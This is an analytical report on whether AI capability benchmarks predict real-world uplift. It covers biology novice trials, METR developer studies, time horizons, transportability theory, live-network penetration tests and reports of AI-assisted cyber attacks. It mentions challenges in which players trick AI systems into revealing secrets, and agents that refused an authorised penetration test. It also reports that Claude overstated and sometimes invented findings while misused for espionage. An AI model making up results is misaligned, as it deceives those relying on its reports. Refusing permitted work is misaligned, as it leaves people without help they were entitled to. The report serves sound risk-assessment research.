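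Once the company follows the rule, it also loses evidence it needs to check the evaluation, because it no longer observes outcomes for the changes it ships or rejects on the evaluation alone. If big gains in score stopped helping customers, the results of the remaining A/B tests could look the same as before. Schultzberg proposes running A/B tests on a random fraction of the changes that the rule would have shipped.

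AI developers who rely on capability tests also rarely learn what people could have done with their models, because they release low-scoring models without a laboratory trial and put safeguards on high-scoring ones. They can't release a dangerous model to find out, but they could pay for laboratory trials of a few randomly chosen low-scoring models.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

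Two studies from February 2026 measured how much AI helps people with little or no biology experience. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested them on questions and programming problems from eight benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested them in a real laboratory, on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. In both studies, the comparison group could use the internet but not AI.

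| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 on written questions, 47 on programming tasks | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on a task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Result without AI | About 5% accuracy | 5 of 76 (6.6%) completed the core workflow |
| Result with AI | Over 17% accuracy | 4 of 77 (5.2%) completed it |
| Estimated effect of AI | 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | 1.42 times on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

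In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' accuracy rose about 3.5-fold with AI. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The gain was largest on a programming task, where the average score rose from 17% to 78%. The one task on which novices without AI did slightly better was a long virology problem for which every participant received the key scientific paper.

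AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research tasks, the scores were 61% and 42%. So a model's own score could overstate how well novices would do with it, even on the same task and without laboratory work. The pattern reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone 21%. However, some participants had found questions from that test online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

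In the laboratory, the main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. AI made no detectable difference to that outcome, but the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including 69% against 55% for growing cells. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached the step in 21 of them. The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that combined the tasks after the results were in. The same model gives an 86% probability that AI helped.

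### What the gap can show

The laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62 is well below the 3.5-fold gain on the computer-based tests, so using the gain in test accuracy to estimate the gain in laboratory success would probably have given too high a figure, at least for these novices and models. Forecasters also expected more than the trial found. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

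The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gives novices no help. Only nine people completed the core workflow. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The two studies also do not cleanly test whether test accuracy is a good surrogate for laboratory success. They had different participants, tasks and measures of success, any of which could explain some of the gap. A proper test would give the same people access to several AI models of different ability and measure how both their test accuracy and their laboratory success changed.

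Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss hands-on skills, and that novices may not know how to get good answers from a model or notice bad ones. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), gives more weight to the models' own mistakes. It examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. In the original analysis, 56 people had requested the right materials but only 12 had succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had, on their last attempt, used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore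 have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), instead of 12 out of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those who chose unworkable materials or methods might have failed at the practical stage anyway.

A computer-based test can measure problems in choosing materials, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They expect that trials with such models could find a larger effect, but in November 2026 they still described those trials as in the future.

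Models can also do better in a real laboratory than in a test. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological tasks for AI agents, includes one in which a model writes instructions for a laboratory robot. The model succeeded in all three trials on a real robot, a higher success rate than in simulation. This is probably because the researchers kept showing the model its error messages until the program ran, whereas in simulation the model didn't always check its own work. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, but they suggest that feedback can matter more than whether a task is simulated.

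### Experienced software developers

Another comparison comes from software development, with experts instead of novices. In early 2025, METR had experienced developers (16, according to the programmer Simon Willison) list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Models at the time could already solve many benchmark programming problems, so an analyst relying on those scores would have expected AI to save time.

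METR started a second study in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers the second study unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some developers refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. AI probably helps most with the missing tasks and developers, so METR thinks the true speed-up is larger than its estimates.

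The change between the two studies suggests that better models brought better results, but we can't estimate the size of the effect from it. The studies also show that collecting pairs gets harder as AI becomes more useful, because it is harder to find out how people would do without it. The same problem may apply to criminals, because a baseline measured before they had AI gradually goes out of date and nobody can measure a new one.

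### What biorisk evaluations measure

AI companies' own evaluations mostly left out what the laboratory trial tested. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the tests that eight companies had reported for their latest models. They found no published biorisk evaluations from four of the companies. At the others they reviewed in detail, automatically graded questions made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

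Ho and Berg argue that a low score on these questions is reassuring, while a high score is hard to interpret. A person who can't get correct answers from an AI probably can't get much practical help from it either. But correct answers may not be enough, because making a biological weapon also takes manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory. In a likelihood function, a high score would therefore be probable whether a model helps novices a lot or only a little. By mid-2025, models had also reached or passed expert level on most of the published benchmarks, so high scores had become the usual result.

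Other evaluations came with too little detail to interpret. Anthropic, for example, defined a significant additional risk in one trial as five times a baseline performance of 25%. That threshold would be 125%, which is possible only if the scoring scale goes above 100%, and the company had not published the scale.

Even so, Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely right to add protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the evidence could not rule out a serious risk, though they did not claim that the evidence established one.

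Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a harder group still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risks. Trials are still needed to establish whether they do in practice.

The trial by Hong and colleagues addresses the objection about manual skill but not the one about access, since participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg had warned that such trials could overestimate how much AI helps because of the equipment, or underestimate it because real attackers might have more time and motivation.

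### Correlates of uplift

Vaccine researchers sometimes estimate protection from an immune measurement called a correlate of protection. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, proposes a similar approach for AI, called "correlates of uplift". SecureBio would run a few expensive trials with people and use them to calibrate cheap tests that developers can repeat on every new model.

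The proposal is part of a hierarchy of evidence that runs from theoretical arguments, the weakest kind, through evaluations on a computer and trials with people to actual incidents, the strongest. SecureBio considers evaluations the best cheap evidence available but accepts that the connection between scores and potential harm is poorly understood.

To find correlates, researchers would record how participants used AI during a trial and identify where its advice helped or failed. They would then check whether a benchmark detects the same strengths and failures. A good benchmark should distinguish a model that led participants into a common mistake from a newer one that avoided it. Rodriguez and colleagues have in effect taken a first step by comparing the advice old and new models gave on the same task.

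Benchmark scores may not predict outcomes outside the benchmark. One reader replied to SecureBio that the method requires many assumptions, because researchers would have to guess whether a participant would have succeeded with better advice. Correcting one mistake may only lead people to the next obstacle. A developer could train a model on material close to the benchmark, which would raise its score without making it more useful in a laboratory. A correlate that predicts outcomes for novices might not predict them for trained biologists, just as a surrogate endpoint validated for one class of drugs may fail for another.

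A trial can cost less than a benchmark. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the laboratory trial, reports in an essay for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. SecureBio describes a larger gap, with benchmarks costing tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and large trials costing millions. Righetti sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger problem than cost. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and companies released four leading models while it was running. Righetti therefore recommends about two trials a year to check the benchmarks, with benchmarks covering the models released in between.

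### How much one pair can support

SecureBio considers the trial by Hong and colleagues the only uplift study so far that is large enough. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier published studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. So biology has only one usable pair of a benchmark score and a real-world outcome. The score in that pair is poorly defined because participants could switch freely among models from three companies and received new models during the trial.

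The computer-based study can supply a rough estimate of the score effect. If AI raises test accuracy 3.5-fold and laboratory success 1.42-fold, the slope of log success against log accuracy is ln(1.42)/ln(3.5), or 0.28. With that slope, a further doubling of novices' test accuracy would raise laboratory success by about 21%. Including only the uncertainty in the laboratory result, the slope ranges from −0.24 to 0.77, so the same doubling could have an effect anywhere from a 15% fall in laboratory success to a 70% rise. Because the range includes zero, these two results don't by themselves establish that higher scores go with more success.

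The calculation also assumes that an AI with no effect on test accuracy would have no effect in the laboratory, and that the same slope applies to later models. One pair is not enough to test either assumption. A straight line always fits two pairs exactly, so researchers would need at least three to see any scatter around it, and many more to measure that scatter well. If five trials gave an R² of 0.81, the 95% interval for the true R² would run from about 0.01 to 0.99, even if each trial had measured its effects perfectly. With 20 trials and the same R², the interval would be 0.58 to 0.92, but running 20 trials would take ten years at two a year.

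Researchers could collect pairs of benchmark scores and trial results faster by testing several AI models in each trial. Righetti notes that most of the cost is fixed, so adding a model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place. But each model would need its own group of participants, and with completion rates near 5%, those groups would have to be large. Pairs from one trial would also share the same tasks and laboratory, so they would provide less information than the same number of pairs from separate trials.

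## Human reference groups and threat-actor skill

Few trials measure both a benchmark score and a real-world outcome, so analysts often interpret a score by comparing it with people's scores on the same test. A defined group of people who serve this purpose is a reference population. For example, an analyst might argue that a model as good as professional hackers on a set of exercises gives a criminal a professional's chance of breaking into a network. The full argument is:

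1. The model matches a group of people, G, on the test.
2. G succeeds at the real task at a known rate.
3. The test measures the same ability in models as in people.
4. Therefore, someone using the model has about G's chance of success.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the user gets as much from the model as the model can do on its own.

### How testers obtain a human baseline

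The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Zhang and colleagues cite its developers' 2025 finding that a leading AI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities.

The percentage of experts a model beats depends on the conditions under which the experts took the test. They averaged 22.2% with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except AI and colleagues. In a real laboratory, they could ask a colleague or spend a day on the problem. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, a model that beats 94% of them is about 1.55 standard deviations above their average. If better conditions raised every expert's score by half a standard deviation, the same model would beat 85% of them, and if they raised it by a full standard deviation, 71%. A small sample also makes the percentage uncertain.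 If a model beat 47 out of 50 experts, the 95% interval for the share of all such experts it would beat would be 83% to 99%.

The marking also exaggerates differences between groups. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for identifying all the correct ones. If every question had five statements and the judgements were independent, the experts' score of 22.2% would correspond to judging 74% of statements correctly. Novices with AI scored 27.7%, which would correspond to 77%. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, which would correspond to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Novices with AI therefore outperformed the experts, but by a small margin per statement, and Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time.

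Most of the novices who answered written questions were hourly staff who received no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them less reason to try hard than someone planning an attack would have.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks AI developers to report the number, qualifications and resources of the people in a human baseline, how testers recruited them, and how their test differed from the AI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they fell noticeably short. Without details of the human baseline, "expert level" could describe the performance of anyone from a graduate student with little time to a specialist with a full week.

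### Success rates by level of attacker

A precise match with a reference population is useful only if we know how often that population succeeds at the real task. Cyber risk models often classify attackers using the five operational capacity (OC) levels that Nevo and colleagues defined in 2024. OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 covers professionals who attack opportunistically, and OC3 includes criminal syndicates such as the ransomware group in the running example. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations, and OC5 covers their top-priority operations.

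Success rates for these levels are mostly guesswork. Murray and colleagues estimated them from threat intelligence, historical cases and expert review, with one expert checking each of the nine baseline models. Case histories leave out most failed attempts, so they can't supply the denominator of a success rate. Thirty known break-ins would mean a 60% success rate if there were 50 attempts, but 25% if there were 120. Murray and colleagues also found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped low-level or high-level attackers more, so their results don't offer a simple rule for filling the gaps.

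The levels also describe whole operations, whereas most human baselines describe individuals answering questions. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, and proposes specifying six attributes before a test:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
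- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time

A good model might make up for a lack of the first two. It would help less with a lack of servers, money or accomplices, so an amateur with professional-level advice may still be far less likely to succeed than a professional. For some attackers, a human baseline is hardly possible. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, but testers can't recruit such a programme as a reference group.

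### Measurement invariance between people and models

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if members with the same ability have the same chance of solving each item, whichever group they belong to:

P(solves item | θ, person) = P(solves item | θ, AI model), for every item and every θ.

The argument from human groups depends on the fact that people's skills tend to occur together. Someone who can solve hard hacking exercises can usually also keep notes, read a screen and notice when a plan has failed, although the exercises may not test any of that. Success in real attacks also depends on those untested skills, which an AI model may lack even if it matches the professionals' score.

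AIRTBench is a set of 70 challenges in which the player attacks an AI system, for instance by tricking it into revealing a secret. Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models on the challenges, usually ten times each, and compared them with people who had tried the same challenges online.

| Challenge | People who solved it | Average human time | Models that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| bear4 | 148 of 180 (82%) | 42 hours | 9, in 0.4 to 1.4 minutes |
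| extractor2 | 99 of 444 (22%) | 50 hours | None |
| turtle | 4 of 69 (6%) | 1,297 hours | 3, in 0.3 to 18.4 minutes |
| brig1 | 5 of 90 (6%) | 2,440 hours | None |

No model solved extractor2, but 99 people did. Only 6% of the people who tried turtle solved it, yet even Llama 4, a weak model that solved only seven challenges, solved it in one run out of ten. Llama 4 never solved bear4, although among people the odds of solving bear4 were about 75 times the odds of solving turtle. If the same ratio held for Llama 4, a 10% success rate on turtle would imply about 89% on bear4. The single success may have been lucky, and different people chose to try each challenge, but it is hard to see how one ranking of difficulty could fit both people and this model.

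The human times are less informative. An average of 1,297 hours is 54 days without a break, so the times probably include days when people were doing something else. That would inflate Dawson and colleagues' estimate that models are more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges.

Today's models are much stronger and may solve some of the challenges that defeated all 12, but their skills still seem uneven. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two that rank highest on its general capability index.

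### Time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, where length means how long a task takes a skilled person. METR pays people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, t. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve:

log odds of success = α − β log₂ t.

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log odds are zero, which is 2^(α/β). If a model has a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, the curve predicts that it will solve 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes. These task lengths are the times humans take, and the AI is usually much faster.

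By May 2026, models had nearly reached the limit of what METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* could measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update added longer tasks and found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, but the models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement.

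METR's task suite combines software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its headline time horizon is not specific to hacking. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. For hacking, *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares speeds instead. It reports that an AI agent finished very easy challenges 799 times as fast as people, but that its advantage fell towards zero on harder ones. No single conversion between human time and AI performance would fit both the easy and the hard challenges.

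### Whose time counts

METR times professionals who average about five years' experience, most of them from leading universities. They are new to each task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the system would be faster than these professionals, and many criminals would be slower. If a criminal group took three times as long on every task, a model's 40-hour horizon would be 120 hours in the group's time. A risk analyst therefore needs to know whose completion times a horizon is based on before comparing it with an attacker's skill.

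The human times are also uncertain. METR typically gets about four attempts per task, and uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement. Only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more had measured times (METR, 2026). A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore much more certain than any particular model's horizon, but estimating p for one model requires that model's horizon.

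The time a task takes people also may not indicate how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated each task's difficulty for 26 AI models and compared it with human time. The two were closely related overall, but tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They recommend checking for ranges like this whenever someone adds longer tasks or applies the method to another field. This check would reveal some failures of invariance, but not whether the tasks represent real work.

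A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, not an even chance on each one. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon in length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, an attacker who could try three times would succeed on 88% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and an even chance per attempt on the mixed tasks, the attacker would succeed on 63%.

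A fixed 50% threshold ignores the fact that people fail some tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead finds the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It is better suited to the argument from human groups because it compares a model with people on the same tasks. But METR notes that its testers often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting those failures understates human reliability, which makes the models look better by comparison.

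### A model alone and a model with a user

Scores and time horizons usually describe a model working by itself, whereas p is the success rate of an attacker who has access to the model. The attacker's skill affects how much the model helps. Suppose that a model's advice is right 60% of the time. The user succeeds by following good advice or by recovering from bad advice:

p = 0.6 × P(follows good advice) + 0.4 × P(recovers from bad advice).

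If a model's advice is good 60% of the time, a novice who follows 80% of the good advice and recovers from 5% of the bad would succeed 50% of the time. A professional who follows 95% of the good advice and recovers from 40% of the bad would succeed 73% of the time. The model's own success rate therefore overstates how often the novice would succeed and understates how often the professional would.

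In the computer-based biology study, models alone often beat novices using them. Of the novices with AI, 83% tried to verify its output, and about half expressed uncertainty when models gave different answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some novices rejected good advice, though the study did not randomly assign how much people deferred. A user who can hand the whole task to an AI agent avoids that mistake, so the model's own success rate becomes more relevant as agents improve. The user still has to choose a sensible task, provide whatever the agent lacks and recognise when it has failed.

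Researchers can measure the combination of person and model directly by fixing the task and varying the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot in which participants were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design doesn't require anyone to work without AI, which many developers in METR's earlier study had refused to do. Because both groups had AI, however, it measures the gain from one model to the next, not the total effect of having AI. The pilot also used a single research task, so the 1.8 can't be used directly in a model of ransomware. A similar trial that also varied participants' skill could show whether a stronger model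 helps novices and professionals equally, which neither group's test score would show.

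## Carrying test results over to real attacks

A trial of people working with AI measures their success rate only under the conditions of that trial. Real attackers face different targets, defenders and time limits. In the early 2010s, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a formal theory of transportability, meaning the conditions under which a relationship found in one setting can be applied to another. An analyst can use the theory to work out whether a test result carries over to real attacks and what extra data that would require.

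### Reweighting a test result

Pearl and Bareinboim start with one causal diagram for both settings, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The analyst then adds a marker, S, pointing at every variable that may behave differently in the two settings. They call the result a selection diagram. A very simple one for break-ins is

AI's ability → success ← defences ← S

S points at defences because more real companies than test targets have them. No arrow runs from S to success, which amounts to assuming that the same AI beats a defended target equally often in the test and in the field. If that is true, the analyst can keep the test's success rates and average them using the field's mix of targets:

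P\*(success | do(m)) = Σ P(success | do(m), d) × P\*(d), summed over d.

P refers to the test, P\* to the field, and d to whether the target is defended. The expression do(m) means somebody assigned model m to the attacker. In the field, skilled groups may choose better models, so comparing groups directly would mix up the effects of skill and model.

Suppose that an AI breaks into 60% of undefended targets and 10% of defended ones.

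| Setting | Share of targets defended | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 10% | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Field | 80% | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.20 |

An analyst who used the test's overall rate for the field would overestimate success almost threefold.

The mix of targets also affects how informative a score is about a model. A second AI that breaks into 60% of undefended and 30% of defended targets would have an average success rate of 57% in a test with 36 undefended and four defended targets, and 36% in the field. A score of 24 out of 40 on that test is only about 1.1 times as probable for the second AI as for the first, yet the second would succeed nearly twice as often in real attacks.

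If the test contains no defended targets, reweighting is impossible. The field rate is then 0.12 + 0.8q, where q is the unmeasured success rate against defended targets, so the field rate could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.92. Assuming that defences never help the attacker lowers the upper limit to 0.60. Any narrower range has to come from judgement. For example, an expert who puts q between 0.05 and 0.20 implies a field rate between 0.16 and 0.28. Adding more undefended targets to the test would not help, and adding a few defended ones would still leave q uncertain. If the AI failed against all four defended targets in a test, the 95% interval for q would still reach 0.60.

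The assumption that no arrow runs from S to success can also fail. For example, "defended" might mean antivirus software in the test but a team watching the network day and night in a real attack. The diagram would then need that arrow, and the reweighted figure would be too high. Finer categories can solve this, but six yes-or-no conditions give 64 combinations, more than the 40 tasks in Cybench.

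### How tests differ from attacks

Whether a task is representative depends on the attack it stands for. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, advise evaluators to identify the decision at stake, the threat model and the critical capabilities before designing tasks. In their main example, the attacker is a software developer who works at a critical infrastructure facility. Moving through the internal network is a critical skill for this attacker, but researching the target from outside is not. A test built for this insider would be a poor guide to attacks by the ransomware group, which starts outside the network.

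Making a test more realistic in one respect can make it worse in another. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model with internet access may look up a known software flaw when the test is meant to measure whether it can discover one. Testers can prevent this by cutting off internet access, but that makes the test less realistic because real attackers have it.

The main differences between tests and attacks push in both directions:

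| Condition | Typical test | Real attack | Likely error in the test's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | None | People and software detect and respond | Too high |
| Unknown target | A solution exists | There may be no usable weakness | Too high |
| Being noticed | Costs nothing | May end the attack | Too high |
| Time | Hours, or a fixed computing budget | Weeks or months | Too low |
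| Choice of victim | The tester decides | The attacker can look for the weakest | Too low |
| Human help | The model works alone | People choose targets and correct mistakes | Usually too low |
| Safeguards and access | Testers get full access | The model may refuse, or its developer may ban the user | Too high for closed models |

Even the best simulated networks share some of these limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on networks that experts built for the purpose. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), these networks currently lack active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts.

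To correct a test score for the effect of alerts, an analyst needs a separate detection rate for each AI agent, measured against realistic defences. A general rate isn't enough, because the chance of being noticed depends partly on the agent. Suppose that two agents' attacks each succeed 60% of the time if nobody notices them and 10% of the time otherwise. Both agents would score 60% on a test network without alerts. If defenders noticed the more careful agent in 30% of real attacks, its attacks would succeed 45% of the time. If they noticed the other in 80%, its attacks would succeed 20% of the time.

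Test limits can also make a model look less capable than it would be in a real attack. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks with a limit of two million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and 10.5 hours with ten million. A patient attacker could use far more tokens than that on one valuable target.

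Attackers choose their victims, so the weights in the formula should reflect the mix of companies attacked rather than the mix of all companies. Suppose 80 of every 100 companies are defended, and a group can recognise and skip three-quarters of those. It then attacks 20 undefended and 20 defended companies, and its success rate is 0.35 instead of 0.20. If it also picks out companies with other weaknesses, such as old software, the rate will be even higher.

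Much of the table applies to biology, though with different weights. Besides the equipment and time differences discussed earlier, suppliers and authorities may notice a real attempt, which would make a laboratory trial's success rate too high an estimate for real attacks. Choosing a weak victim probably matters less than in cyber attacks, because much of the difficulty comes before there is any victim. In both fields, the direction of the total error depends on the size of each effect, and nobody has measured most of them.

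### Professionals and AI agents on a live network

Researchers can remove some of the differences between a test and a real attack by testing on a real network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals to look for weaknesses for up to ten hours each, and ran several AI agents on the same networks. The professionals and the agents all had permission and an ordinary student account. The score for each confirmed weakness rose with its severity and with the technical skill it required.

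The best agent ranked ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and nine of its 11 submissions were valid. It used ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built to run several agents under a supervisor. A second version, which used only GPT-5, ranked ahead of five of the professionals, but only 55% of its submissions were valid. Three other agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled.

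Three of the agents also have scores on Cybench:

| Agent | Cybench tasks solved | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in CyAgent | 35% | 23.6 |

The two GPT-5 agents did about equally well on Cybench, and Lin and colleagues attribute the small difference to chance, but on the live network one scored nearly three times as high as the other. Cybench tasks are short and self-contained, so a scaffold that helps an agent plan and keep track of a long job makes little difference there. The two agents that used CyAgent ranked in the opposite order on the network from their order on Cybench. This reversal could easily be luck, since each agent had only one run on the network, and Lin and colleagues note that their samples were too small for statistical tests.

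The university's IT staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have stopped, so the results overstate what an attacker could achieve, by an unknown amount. The time limit had the opposite effect, because professional tests of this kind usually last one or two weeks, and so did the lack of human help. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS missed four weaknesses that professionals found, but it found each of them at least once when the researchers gave it hints, so a person who could point it in the right direction might have got considerably more out of it.

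Every professional found at least one critical weakness. An attacker on a large network can fail at almost every opening and still get in. If each of 100 independent openings gave a 2% chance of success, the chance of getting in through at least one would be 87%. Real openings are not independent, but isolated exercises could still understate the danger to a large organisation in this way. Lin and colleagues note that attackers were already using AI successfully when leading models solved about half or fewer of the tasks on benchmarks such as Cybench. They infer that the benchmarks miss important features of real attacks. They may be right, but attackers who can choose among many openings could also succeed often with a model that fails half of its exercises.

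The study measured weaknesses found rather than attacks completed, and it gave extra credit for technical difficulty, which criminals have no reason to value. The models it tested are more than a year old. The study is better evidence about which features of a test matter than about the value of p for a current model.

### Reports of real attacks

Evidence from attacks by real criminals and spies does not depend on how realistic a test is. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude in September 2025 against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting to attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.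 Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the group had to check its results.

Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" without giving a number. If there were four, the success rate was 13%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 31%. Few reports allow even this rough a calculation, but the result is hard to use because Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, which may have stopped attacks that would have succeeded, and it could not see what the group did with other tools. The group was also well resourced and chose valuable targets, so the figure can't be applied to ransomware attacks on small companies without adjusting for both differences.

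Most reports, like the case histories discussed earlier, give successes without the number of attempts. Reporting adds a further unknown:

expected number of reported break-ins = attempts × p × share of break-ins reported.

If half of successful break-ins are reported, a count of 20 reports is equally probable with 100 attempts and p = 0.4 or with 1,000 attempts and p = 0.04, so the Bayes factor between the two is 1. If reports double, then p, the number of attempts or the share reported could have doubled. An analyst who knew the share reported could still estimate attempts × p, which would provide a check on the total in the ransomware model but not on the estimate for any single step.

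*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, listed 289 published attacks by 17 November 2026 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. There were 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to that date. The share in which AI carried out attack work with some autonomy rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. The database warns that it counts what people noticed and wrote up. An attack run by AI is more newsworthy than one in which a criminal used a chatbot to draft an email, so the rising share may partly reflect what gets published. Only 57 of the 289 cases had two or more independent publishers.

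Each organisation that publishes such reports sees a different part of the problem. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Google's work for organisations that have suffered attacks, on Gemini and on the group's own research. Victims who call in investigators have usually had a serious incident, so this work will include few failed attacks. AI developers see attempts, but only by people they catch. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Such a sample would miss skilled attackers who hide well or run a model on their own computers.

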